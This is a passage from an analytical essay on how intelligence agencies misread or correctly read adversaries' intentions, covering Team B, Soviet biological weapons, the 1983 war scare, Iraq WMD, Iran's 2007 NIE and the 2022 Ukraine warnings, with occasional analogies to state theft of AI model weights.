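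The exercise still has defenders. Stephen Rosen, a Harvard political scientist who commented on Garthoff's paper, agreed that Team B had made errors but thought it had forced analysts to recognise that Soviet leaders saw nuclear weapons differently. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of the report, and its introduction argues that mirror-imaging still distorts American assessments of adversaries. *Team B the Reality Behind the Myth*, written ten years after the exercise, connects it with Washington's later move away from the doctrine of mutual assured destruction. That connection would be evidence of Team B's influence in America, but not of what Soviet leaders thought.

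### The submarine detector that nobody found

Missile submarines were the safest part of the American nuclear force because the Soviet navy couldn't find them in the open ocean. Submarines are located mainly by listening for them, and Soviet listening equipment was behind American equipment. From the mid-1960s Soviet scientists worked hard on other methods, such as detecting a submarine's magnetic effects or its faint surface wake. In 1975 the agencies nevertheless judged that the Soviets had "little potential" for solving the problem within ten years.

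Team B objected that the agencies poorly understood the research they were dismissing, partly because American scientists had done little similar work. This was a fair reason to be less certain, and the team sensibly asked for an independent scientific review. But it also argued that after so much spending "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". From this it inferred that the Soviets might already have some detectors in service, unnoticed, and would deploy more within a few years.

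A calculation with invented numbers shows the error in the inference. Suppose an analyst initially gives a 50 percent chance that the research has failed, a 30 percent chance that the Soviets have a detector American intelligence would notice, and a 20 percent chance that they have one it would miss. The analyst then looks and finds nothing, which rules out the noticeable detector. The other two possibilities keep their proportions, so the chance of failure rises to 71 percent and the chance of a hidden detector to 29 percent. Team B was right that a hidden system had become more likely, but the chance that any detector existed had fallen from 50 to 29 percent, and the chance of failure had risen by more than the chance of a hidden system.

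The Soviet Union did not produce the feared submarine detector. In 1981 the CIA still rated Soviet defences against missile submarines as poor, because Soviet forces could not find the submarines in the open ocean.

### Biological weapons

Analysts would have done better to suspect a hidden programme in the case of biological weapons. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise while developing biological weapons. Biopreparat and military laboratories eventually employed tens of thousands of people between them.

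Western governments had some warning. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Washington suspected an illegal weapons programme, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some American scientists found plausible. The American government later accused Moscow of breaking the treaty, but it didn't know how large or advanced the programme was. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described work on antibiotic-resistant plague bacteria and a programme reportedly about ten times larger than Western intelligence had thought. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

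Mirror-imaging probably contributed to this failure. American officials had decided that germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and they would naturally have expected the Soviets to agree. Soviet scientists made a similar mistake. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, said after his own defection that he had believed the United States was secretly running a similar programme until he visited American sites in 1991.

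The absence of evidence was also much less informative about the biological programme than about missiles. If the Soviet Union had built 500 ICBM launchers, satellites would have photographed many of them, so their absence from the photographs was strong evidence against a large force. A satellite could photograph a Biopreparat factory without revealing whether its tanks held vaccine or anthrax. An analyst therefore has to ask how likely the available sources would be to detect a programme if it existed. An operation to steal model weights needs a small team and ordinary offices, so in this respect it is more like the biological programme than the missile force.

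### The 1983 war scare

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. He began RYAN, a worldwide effort to detect the preparations, named after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Garthoff calls it an "unparalleled alert" that lasted through much of the decade and peaked in late 1983. Soviet officers in Western capitals had to report signs such as lights in government buildings at night and the movements of senior officials.

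Much of what is known about RYAN comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He said his colleagues reported alarming signs because Moscow asked for them, even though they did not believe an attack was coming. Those reports gave Moscow more to worry about. Most of the signs, such as officials working late, were also poor evidence because they could have many causes. Soviet leaders may have been mirror-imaging too, because their own doctrine envisaged using a military exercise as cover for an attack.

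Events in 1983 made matters worse. President Reagan announced a missile defence plan in March, Soviet fighters shot down a South Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to station new missiles in West Germany. From 7 to 11 November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed nuclear launch procedures. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, the senior American air force intelligence officer in Europe, advised against raising American readiness in response, and the exercise ended without incident.

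In a Special NIE of May 1984, the agencies judged that Soviet leaders did not believe war was imminent. They explained the alarmed statements from Moscow largely as propaganda, meant partly to turn Western Europeans against the new missiles, and most of the military activity as ordinary training and responses to American deployments. The propaganda explanation was reasonable, since Soviet leaders did want to stop the missiles. But leaders who spread propaganda can also be afraid, and the analysts gave readers little sense that they might be wrong.

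Perroots raised the matter again when he retired in 1989, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board investigated. In February 1990 it concluded that Soviet fears had probably been genuine, that the estimate had been much too confident, and that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" without knowing it. The same board had sponsored Team B in 1976 because it thought the NIEs understated Soviet ambition.

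The board may have overcorrected. Historians such as Simon Miles argue from Soviet bloc records that Soviet commanders understood that Able Archer was an exercise and that the leadership never came close to ordering an attack. RYAN shows that Soviet leaders took the possibility of a surprise attack seriously, but not that they expected one that week. The 1984 analysts may therefore have been right that Soviet leaders did not expect imminent war, but wrong to be so sure and to attribute so much of the alarm to propaganda.

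### Why the corrections came too late

No fixed adjustment would have corrected the estimates across the whole period. Someone who studied only the years from 1957 to 1961 would have advised the agencies to lower their forecasts, which would have made those of the later 1960s worse. Team B reviewed the NIEs up to 1975 and told the agencies that they consistently underestimated the Soviet effort. By then the agencies had begun to overestimate modernisation, but nobody could fully check a ten-year forecast made in 1975 until 1985.

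Team B was right that the agencies sometimes relied on American assumptions about what Moscow wanted, but exposing this did not reveal what Soviet leaders wanted. Team B replaced those assumptions with its own, and its forecasts were no better than the agencies'.

Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, concluded that the agencies should stop assessing intentions because intentions were impossible to know. Team B had a good answer, which was that analysts who avoid the subject still make assumptions about it. In the 1960s, for example, analysts forecast a small Soviet missile force because they assumed that Moscow wanted a small one. Richard Betts, a Columbia University political scientist, offered a more practical approach, using the NIE process to separate what analysts have observed from what they have deduced and what they are guessing.

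The CIA's reviewers recommended in 1989 that the agencies compare each new forecast with all those of the previous ten years, because year-to-year comparisons hid the trend. An estimate of whether a state intends to steal model weights would be harder to check this way. Satellites eventually showed how many missiles the Soviet Union had built, but a successful theft, or a decision not to attempt one, might never become known.

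## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: concealment read as possession

After the United States and its allies drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991, UN inspectors entered the country to find and destroy its weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, biological and chemical arms. They uncovered a nuclear programme far larger than any intelligence service had supposed. In November 1990 American analysts had judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a bomb before the late 1990s, because they had detected no formal, coordinated programme. But Iraq had been trying several ways of enriching uranium and had come much closer to a weapon than almost anyone expected.

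The Silberman-Robb Commission, a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, found in its Iraq chapter, *Case Study*, that this surprise influenced American estimates for years afterwards. In 1990 analysts had treated a lack of evidence as reassuring, but later they gave it very little weight. In 1994 they agreed that Iraq was determined to rebuild its nuclear programme secretly, and would probably do it with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate out the uranium needed for a bomb. They thought the work had not begun and would take five to seven years once it did. By October 1997 they still had no firm evidence of a start, but because six years had passed since the war, they could no longer be certain that Iraq hadn't already begun.

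Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. A review group whose report the CIA later published found that American analysis up to the invasion relied heavily on information from before then.

### The October 2002 estimate

In September 2002, as Congress debated war, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraqi weapons. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, the intelligence agencies had never written one devoted to Iraq's WMD. On 1 October they issued the National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). The table compares its main judgments with findings from *Regime Strategic Intent* and its companion volumes, which the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led search team, produced in 2004.

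| Judgment in October 2002 | Confidence | What the search team found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq has chemical weapons | High | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991, and nothing credible suggests it resumed production |
| Iraq has biological weapons | High | Iraq appears to have destroyed its undeclared weapons in 1991 and 1992, and it abandoned the programme by 1996 |
| Iraq has missiles that exceed the UN's 150 km limit | High | Correct |
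| Iraq has no nuclear weapon but is likely to have one by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | Saddam Hussein ended the programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it |

The analysts had low confidence about what Saddam would do, such as when he would use these weapons or whether he would share them with al-Qaeda in desperation. But they had high confidence that they were "not detecting portions of these weapons programs". Secrecy is a reason to suspect that a state is hiding something, but high confidence in particular hidden programmes needs more evidence. The analysts pointed mainly to what Iraq had concealed before 1991 and to its "vigorous" deception since.

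In December 2000 the agencies estimated Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile at 100 tons or less. In 2002 they wrote that Saddam probably had at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500, much of it added in the previous year, but admitted they had "little specific information" about the stockpile.

### Tubes, Curveball and missing records

Most agencies based the nuclear judgment largely on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in a conventional rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Specialists at the Department of Energy concluded that they were poorly suited to centrifuges. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) agreed and thought artillery rockets far more likely, citing how many tubes Iraq wanted, how it had tested them, and how little effort it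 made to hide the purchases. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, but analysts who favoured the centrifuge theory called this a cover story. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had wanted them for 81-mm rockets.

The Energy Department nevertheless accepted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The other signs included purchases of magnets and machine tools, activity at suspect sites, and efforts to strengthen the workforce of weapons scientists. The Iraq Survey Group confirmed part of this, finding that the regime had stopped its former nuclear scientists from leaving and had raised their pay in the late 1990s to retain them. But a government that only wanted to keep the option of a bomb would do this too, so the evidence could not show that work had resumed. There were also reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, which INR called "highly dubious".

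The agencies relied on an informant code-named Curveball for their claims about biological weapons. He supplied virtually all the information about mobile laboratories for making germ weapons, and he had invented it. The Silberman-Robb Commission blamed Defense Department officers for not checking him and CIA analysts for trusting stories that matched what they already believed. Serious doubts about him arose within the agencies before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the UN in February 2003, but nobody told Powell. The commissioners also criticised the daily articles that the agencies wrote for the president, because several reports on one subject looked like corroboration even when they all came from a single source.

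Finally, analysts took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as evidence. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2006) found that in each part of the NIE, they had treated Iraqi deception as a sign that Iraq meant to preserve and hide its weapons. They treated gaps in Iraq's paperwork the same way. Because the records did not account for every Scud-type missile, analysts inferred that Iraq was hiding up to a few dozen. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had kept any after 1991.

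### What Saddam wanted

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his WMD once UN sanctions ended, starting with ballistic missiles and battlefield chemical weapons. Ending the sanctions was his main aim from 1991. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s and that WMD had deterred the Americans from marching on Baghdad in 1991. But he had no written plan for rebuilding and no staff working on one. His lieutenants inferred his goal from knowing him for a long time and from his occasional remarks.

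Saddam had taken only the first of the four steps of intention, which run from a general wish to an operation under way. The NIE's analysts recognised his wish and wrongly inferred that he had acted on it. They also paid little attention to his reason for waiting, which was that discovery of a new weapons programme might ruin his chance of ending sanctions.

Even this account of his wishes is uncertain, because it rests heavily on interviews with captured officials, many of whom feared prosecution and tried to shift blame to people who were dead or abroad. CIA analysts who reviewed the nuclear question in 2006 were more doubtful. They thought Saddam probably kept some intention to get nuclear weapons, but noted credible claims, some from before the war, that he had given up. By then American officials had Saddam in custody and held more than 26 million pages of Iraqi files, though they had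 only partly processed them.

### "Misreading Intentions"

Another CIA review, *Misreading Intentions* (2006), explains why Iraq kept looking guilty. The National Security Archive (2012), a research group that obtains government documents, found the review mentioned in a footnote to the Senate committee's report and waited almost six years for the CIA to release it.

The reviewers traced the misreading to the summer of 1991. Iraqi leaders had expected the inspections to end within weeks and had declared only part of what they owned. When the inspectors proved far more thorough than expected, the leaders panicked and secretly destroyed much of what they had not declared. They also destroyed the records because these would have revealed their earlier lies. Iraq no longer had most of its weapons or the means to prove they were gone. Analysts found this hard to imagine, probably because a government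 with nothing to hide would normally keep the proof.

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who had organised much of the concealment, defected to Jordan. The regime feared that he would tell the UN everything, and decided that it could no longer sustain widespread deception. It planted long-hidden documents on Kamel's chicken farm so that he would take the blame, then handed them over. In February 1996 it made a fuller declaration. In unredacted passages printed by Time, the reviewers described these moves as "clumsy but genuine".

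Iraqi leaders expected credit for their openness. Inspectors and analysts instead took it as proof that Iraq had been hiding a great deal, concluded that it could hide more, and searched harder. The reviewers now think that major concealment ended in 1995. The SASS Institute's *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012) reproduces their admission that analysts spent too little time considering whether Iraq had changed, and that Iraq's statements by the end of 1995 were "for the most part, accurate".

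The reviewers also thought that analysts had viewed Iraq's secrecy in terms of their own priorities. In a passage that appears in The Christian Science Monitor's *Can lessons from Iraq be applied to US-Iran tensions?*, they wrote that analysts had focused more on the hunt for WMD than on what "a paranoid dictatorship" would most want to protect, such as its reputation and security. This is an unusual kind of mirror-imaging, because American analysts assumed that Saddam was guarding the secrets Americans cared about, even though they didn't assume he thought like an American.

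They had some excuse, because Iraq never completely stopped its deception. Until the war, Iraqi officials continued to give the UN false accounts of how they had disposed of biological agents, and the intelligence service ran undeclared laboratories where it tested poisons, some of them on people. An analyst who concluded after 1995 that Iraq was lying would have been right, but would have needed to look harder at what Iraq was lying to protect.

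### Saddam's other reasons, and his view of Washington

The best-known explanation for Saddam's ambiguity about his weapons is that he was bluffing to deter Iran. The Iraq Survey Group reached this conclusion, finding that he feared Iran above all, and he told his interrogators much the same, according to the National Security Archive (2013). *Misreading Intentions* found a general wish to look powerful but no evidence of a concerted effort to maintain an illusion for Iraq's neighbours. Its doubts about the bluff seem justified. Iraq was telling the UN that it had disarmed, which would have undermined a bluff, and after his defeat Saddam had an obvious motive to present his failure to convince anyone of this as a strategy.

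Saddam's fear for his own safety better explains the obstruction of the late 1990s. Investigating how Iraq hid things led the inspectors to the organisations that guarded him. He had reason to think the inspectors might help someone kill or overthrow him. The CIA was backing plots against him at the time, and American officials admitted in January 1999 that they had gathered intelligence through the inspections.

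Saddam also misread the Americans. He thought an invasion unlikely, because the United States already had the military presence in the Gulf that he supposed it wanted. After 11 September 2001 his ministers urged him to offer condolences, so that nobody would associate Iraq with al-Qaeda, and he refused. The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* recounts that he also overrated American spies. When disclosure brought no relief from sanctions, Iraqi leaders concluded that Washington knew they had no weapons and was using the issue as a pretext to remove them. Proving that they had none would therefore have seemed pointless to them, but Washington took their failure to do so as evidence that they were hiding weapons.

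### Would better analysis have changed the answer?

The Silberman-Robb Commission called the NIE "a major intelligence failure" and blamed thin collection, unchecked sources and untested assumptions. It considered it reasonable for analysts to start from the hypothesis that Iraq probably still had weapons, because Iraq had used chemical weapons, hidden a nuclear programme and repeatedly obstructed inspectors, and other major intelligence services believed the same. But the commission found that this hypothesis had hardened into a presumption. Analysts began to require proof that Iraq did not have WMD and to treat contrary information as more deception. They also failed to tell their readers how little evidence they had.

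The political scientist Robert Jervis thought that even the critics expected too much of better analysis. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2010) argued that it would have made the judgments less certain but not fundamentally different. He wrote that the best inference from the evidence can still be false, though people assume that a wrong answer must come from bad reasoning. At several points the analysts' conclusions had made more sense of the information than the alternatives that turned out to be true.

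INR is a good test because it reasoned more carefully than most of the other agencies about the tubes and the African uranium. It still believed that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to maintain the means to build them. It did not dissent from the NIE's key judgments on chemical or biological weapons. Jervis is probably right about those weapons, and careful analysts in October 2002 would have written something like "Iraq probably has some chemical weapons, but we have little recent information".

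Better sources might not have helped either. In September 2002 the CIA received information said to come from a senior official with direct access to Saddam. Three Republican senators who saw the documents wrote that the source had described Iraq as producing and stockpiling chemical weapons. A former head of the CIA's Europe division has publicly disputed this, saying the source reported no active WMD programme. If the senators are right, even a man close to Saddam gave the CIA false information that supported the NIE. The Iraq Survey Group found that only a handful of advisers knew of some of the decisions to disarm.

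Jervis's argument is less convincing on the nuclear question, which the commissioners thought many people would regard as the most important in the NIE. INR considered the evidence "inadequate" to support the judgment that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive effort to get a bomb, and it refused to predict when Iraq might have one. Had the NIE taken this position, its readers would have learned that nobody could show a revived nuclear programme existed, which is more than a loss of confidence.

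The evidence also improved after October. Iraq let inspectors back in that November, and they visited many sites, interviewed scientists and followed up leads from national governments, as a former inspector describes in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*. After the UN ruled in February 2003 that one type of Iraqi missile exceeded the permitted range, Iraq began destroying those missiles. In March the head of the UN's nuclear agency reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. By then, analysts who had held their October views tentatively would have had good reason to reverse the nuclear judgment and to be less confident in the others. Jervis himself criticised intelligence analysts for ignoring what they could learn from the absence of evidence.

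### Pressure from the White House

The Silberman-Robb commissioners found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the assessments, and analysts told them that pressure had never altered a judgment. Jervis reached the same conclusion. *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on the Duck of Minerva blog, quotes his reply to a critic, in which he argued that if pressure explained the assessments, they would also have moved towards the administration's wishes on Saddam's links with terrorists, and that they never did.

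The opposing case is that analysts' denials of political pressure prove little and that other evidence shows it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) notes the argument that the White House caused intelligence leaders to inflate the threat. In July 2002, after talks in Washington, a British official recorded that "intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". That October the CIA released testimony in which a senior intelligence officer judged the chance of an unprovoked Iraqi WMD attack to be low. Policymakers wanted the CIA's director, George Tenet, to say that this was consistent with the president's speech on the threat, and he did. He told senators in 2006 that issuing the statement had been "the wrong thing to do", but he then wrote to them that he had meant only that he should have stayed out of the public debate.

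Pressure can't have created the belief in Iraqi weapons, because the agencies held it before George W. Bush took office. In January 1999 they already believed that Iraq had chemical stockpiles that were ready for use or could easily be made so. But pressure may well have affected how firmly they expressed the belief. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) divided the record at 2002, before which the agencies seemed broadly right about nuclear weapons and missiles. Even the Republican senators who defended the committee's focus on the NIE conceded that the agencies had explained their uncertainties more carefully in earlier assessments.

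Jervis's comparison with terrorism doesn't settle whether political pressure affected the weapons estimates. Analysts who doubted that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda would have had to give up their own view to please the White House, and they resisted. On weapons they already agreed with the White House, so they only had to leave out some doubts, which is easier to do without noticing. The senators' tight deadline would also have made doubts easier to leave out.

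*CIA Declassifies 'Oops' Review on Iraq WMDs*, a 2012 Antiwar.com article, takes the more cynical view that the intelligence had little influence on the decision to invade. Jervis partly agrees, since he thinks no honest reading of the available information would have changed that decision. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why the estimate was wrong.

### A theory that nothing could count against

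The commissioners wrote that analysts had built a theory about the tubes that "almost could not be disproved". The same was true of their wider theory about Iraq. Analysts took any hidden material inspectors found as evidence of weapons, and took a failure to find any as evidence that Iraq had hidden its weapons well. They treated withheld documents as concealment and released documents as evidence of how much Iraq had concealed. The Senate committee had called this a self-reinforcing premise in 2004, because analysts used the assumed weapons to explain the deception and the assumed deception to explain the lack of evidence for weapons.

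Team B had made the same mistake about the Soviet submarine detector. If finding evidence of weapons would have made it more likely that Iraq had them, finding none had to make it less likely, even if only slightly.

Analysts could have guarded against misreading Iraq's concealment by describing beforehand how Iraq would behave if it had disarmed but could not prove it. Such an Iraq would have had incomplete records, a history of lies, nervous officials and other secrets. Most of what analysts observed fitted that description as well as it fitted a hidden arsenal, so it should hardly have changed their judgment. An analyst makes the same error by treating both an intrusion at an AI company as preparation for stealing its model weights and a year without intrusions as a sign of better tradecraft.

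## Iran in 2007 and Ukraine in 2022: intentions read correctly

Governments rarely order an inquiry into an estimate that turned out to be right. Kennedy's advisory board reviewed the Cuban estimate because it had failed, as did a presidential commission and the Senate Intelligence Committee with the Iraq estimate. Investigators in such inquiries can read secret files and question analysts, so failures are much better documented in public than successes, and anyone who relies on the public record sees a biased sample.

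The bias distorts the lessons people draw. Suppose inquiries find mirror-imaging in eight out of ten failed estimates. If investigators would also have found it in eight out of ten successful ones, it doesn't explain the failures. Kent's analysts relied on Soviet precedent in 1962 and were wrong, but they had presumably relied on it many times before and been right, and nobody investigated those occasions. A successful warning can also look like a false alarm if it leads the victim to prepare and the attacker then gives up.

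Two intelligence successes have a good public record, because the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme caused a political row and Washington and London publicised their warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022. These cases can show what kind of evidence analysts had when they were right. Two cases are too few to show how often the agencies are right, though, and much of the Ukraine story comes from officials with reason to be proud of it.

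### Iran: the reversal of 2007

In August 2002 an Iranian dissident group revealed two secret nuclear sites, including a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, if enriched much further, a bomb, so the plant alone did not show which Iran wanted. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections. In May 2005 American analysts still had high confidence that Iran was "determined to develop nuclear weapons" despite international pressure, though they did not consider it immovable.

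By June 2007 the National Intelligence Council had nearly finished an estimate that reached essentially the same conclusion. Then new intelligence arrived. According to Treverton's study of the estimate, which the CIA published, officials stopped the process and reassessed the old evidence alongside the new. They worried that Iran had planted the new information, and they added an annex on what else it might mean. The estimate that the agency heads approved on 27 November was 140 pages long, with 1,500 source notes.

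The government has not published the new evidence, but officials described some of it to journalists. SpaceWar's *Iran intel turnabout hinged on military notes* relays a New York Times report about notes of conversations in which senior Iranian officers complained bitterly about a late 2003 decision to halt an effort to design a nuclear weapon that would fit on a missile. Intercepted conversations supported the notes, though the Times could not tell whether the same officers were speaking. In the Los Angeles Times' *Iran's nuclear ambitions on hold, U.S. agencies conclude*, a former official describes an intercepted call in which a senior Iranian government official was "complaining that the program was suspended".

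Deception did not explain these complaints well. Iran maintained that it had never had a weapons programme, so by faking complaints about a halt it would have revealed to Washington that it had been lying. A frightened government might still do that, so the analysts were right to check whether the complaints were fake. Their colleagues working on Iraq had tended to assume that contrary information was deception.

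The table compares the main judgments of November 2007 with the conclusions of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, in its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015).

| Judgment in November 2007 | Confidence | IAEA conclusion in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian military bodies worked on nuclear weapons under government direction until autumn 2003 | High | Iran made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 |
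| Iran halted its weapons programme in autumn 2003, and the halt lasted at least several years | High | Some activities continued, but not as part of a coordinated effort |
| Iran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007 | Moderate | Iran did some computer modelling of a nuclear device between 2005 and 2009 |
| Iran is at least keeping open the option of nuclear weapons | Moderate to high | The IAEA did not judge Iran's intentions |

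The analysts also wrote that they did not know whether Iran "currently intends to develop nuclear weapons". They were most confident about what Iran had done, less confident about what it was doing, and declined to predict what its leaders would eventually choose. But they inferred from the halt that Iran's leaders weighed pros and cons and might respond to pressure.

### Objections to the estimate

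President Bush released the key judgments on 3 December, partly because he expected them to leak. He called the opening sentence about the halt "eye-popping" and wondered whether the agencies had underestimated Iran because they were trying so hard not to repeat the Iraq mistake. Iran's president called the judgment a great victory, and Goodman and Bowen (2008), in *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"*, thought it had removed any grounds for military action for the foreseeable future.

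The most serious objection was to the analysts' definition of the weapons programme. A footnote limited it to weapon design and secret uranium work, leaving out Iran's declared enrichment. But producing enough enriched uranium is the slow part of making a bomb, and Iran had resumed enrichment in 2006. The agencies still thought Iran would probably be able to produce enough for a weapon between 2010 and 2015. Treverton faults them for not explaining this in the key judgments. Readers who missed the footnote could easily conclude that the danger had passed.

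The analysts attributed the halt mainly to the international pressure that followed the exposure of Iran's nuclear work. Henry Kissinger questioned this explanation, pointing out that the United States had just overthrown Saddam next door. If Iran had stopped because it feared invasion, it might start again as the American army became bogged down in Iraq. The IAEA found no coordinated effort after 2003, which counts somewhat against this prediction, but Iran could have been responding to both international pressure and fear of invasion.

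Others argued that Iran's ballistic missiles, which the estimate didn't discuss, made sense only with nuclear warheads. Treverton cites Phillips's *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* (2008) as an example. This criticism goes too far, since many countries arm ballistic missiles with conventional explosives.

### Did Iran really stop?

The IAEA concluded that Iran's work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some of the relevant skills, and it found no credible signs of weapons work after 2009. This supports the estimate but isn't fully independent confirmation, because the IAEA relied partly on information from member states and may have seen some of the intelligence behind the estimate. Iran Watch's *Questions Remain in "Final" Report on Iran's Alleged Weapons Work* criticizes the inspectors for merely repeating their 2011 evidence on most of the 12 disputed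 issues.

Israel published parts of an Iranian nuclear archive in 2018, and researchers disagree about what it shows. Those at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, think Iran dispersed the work of its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 instead of stopping it. Scholars at Harvard's Belfer Center describe a "halt order" that curtailed the full-scale programme.

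The two accounts can be reconciled. Iran appears to have ended a large, centrally managed effort to build warheads while some scientists continued parts of the research. "Halted" was therefore accurate for the leadership's decision but too strong for the research. The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had allowed for this in the estimate, expressing only moderate confidence that the halt covered the whole programme. Arms Control Association's *The Iran Nuclear NIE of 2007* likewise predicted that an update would acknowledge continuing research without questioning the halt.

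If the later evidence is right, the 2005 judgment was wrong from the start, because Iran's leaders had given up their central weapons effort about 18 months before the agencies described them as determined to get a bomb. The careful procedures that followed the Iraq failure did not expose the error by themselves, since the June 2007 draft repeated it. To correct it, the analysts needed new evidence from inside Iran and the willingness to abandon a position they had held for two years.

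Later officials continued to support the estimate. In March 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told senators that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003, according to Jewish Insider's *Gabbard* (2025).

Khamenei died in the first days of the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026. That July, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons* reported that American agencies thought his son and successor, Mojtaba, wanted a weapon more than his father had, but had not moved to restart work on one. Much of the agencies' information about his views predated the war. The 2007 analysts had warned that any decision to give up the bomb would be "inherently reversible", and a new leader could reverse it.

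### The warning about Ukraine

In the spring of 2021 Russia massed troops near Ukraine but did not attack. When it massed troops there again that autumn, people had a recent example of a threat Russia had not carried out.

American intelligence had better evidence of Russia's intentions in Ukraine than it had of Iran's. Espreso's *Five takeaways from The Post's examination of the road to war* (2022) reprints a Washington Post finding that American agencies had penetrated Russia's political leadership, spy services and military, and found President Vladimir Putin preparing a full-scale invasion. The agencies briefed President Biden in October 2021. Hot Air's *U.S. struggled to convince allies, and Zelensky, of risk of Ukraine invasion* (2022) quotes a passage in which Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, later cited another sign. Putin had sharply increased funding for military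 operations and reserve forces while underfunding other needs, such as the pandemic response.

British officials grew worried at about the same time. Important Russian units had not gone home after an exercise that September, and large stocks of ammunition had stayed in Belarus, on Ukraine's northern border. By December American officials were describing Russian plans for an offensive in early 2022 with 100 battalion groups and about 175,000 troops, as RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* recounts.

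The agencies did not claim that Putin had made a final decision. In December Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said Putin had not, and Biden said he was "convinced" that Putin had decided only in the week before the invasion. Officials at various times suggested that Russia would invade on 20 January or 16 February, but it invaded on 24 February. The wrong dates mattered little to a government deciding whether to send weapons, though each one that passed gave doubters another reason to relax.

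### Why allies disagreed

According to LRT's *'Only Brits and Balts were onboard'* (2022), only Britain and the Baltic states took the American warning seriously. French military intelligence had followed the build-up closely and agreed with the Americans about the troops, but doubted that Russia intended to invade. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later said his services thought conquering Ukraine would have "a monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. They also expected Russia to hold off any attack until the weather improved.

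Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said in late January that Russia was ready to attack but had not decided to. Taken literally, this matched the American position, but Kahl thought an invasion was less likely than the Americans did. He reportedly told the CIA's director shortly before the invasion that it would not happen, and he was in Ukraine for talks when it began.

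Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and his circle also thought an invasion would be irrational, and one intelligence adviser believed until the last moment that Putin was bluffing. But Zelensky also played down the danger because he feared that talk of war would wreck the economy and cause people to flee, so his public calm is poor evidence of what he privately expected. Ukrainian commanders, who had been fighting in the eastern Donbas region since 2014, expected the main attack there and treated the forces north of Kyiv as a diversion. Russian troops outnumbered Ukrainian ones by about 12 to 1 when the advance on the capital began.

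The French were right that Russia would suffer heavy losses. By August 2023 American officials estimated Russian casualties at about 300,000, including 120,000 dead. But the French wrongly assumed that Putin expected this too, the same mistake Kent's analysts had made about Khrushchev. American officials had learned in October 2021 that the Russians thought they could take Kyiv in 72 hours. Putin appears to have believed that Ukrainians would barely resist, and he had seen Western governments respond weakly when he seized Crimea in 2014.

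The allies may also have disagreed because some trusted US intelligence more than others did. Foreign governments had to rely partly on Washington's word for the quality of its sources, and many remembered that US intelligence on Iraq's weapons had been wrong.

### Right about the invasion, wrong about the war

The Intercept (2022) reported that October that American analysts had also expected Russia to win quickly, with Kyiv falling in a week or two at most. According to the article, Washington had secretly withdrawn some of its intelligence personnel, and the CIA had begun planning support for an insurgency. A former senior intelligence official said the CIA "got it completely wrong". The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency admitted that he had questioned Ukraine's will to fight.

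American intelligence seems to have understood Russia better than it understood Ukraine. Analysts could count Russian tanks but not measure morale. Some critics think Western governments would have sent more weapons sooner if they had expected Ukraine to hold out.

Sharing this mistake with Putin may have helped the agencies get the intention right. If they expected Russia to win within days, an invasion would have looked like a harsh but understandable gamble. The French expected a costly war and so found the plan hard to believe. The Americans had strong direct evidence and might have reached the right answer anyway. Access to a rival's plans shows what he intends to do, but not whether the plan will work.

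### What a bluffer would not need

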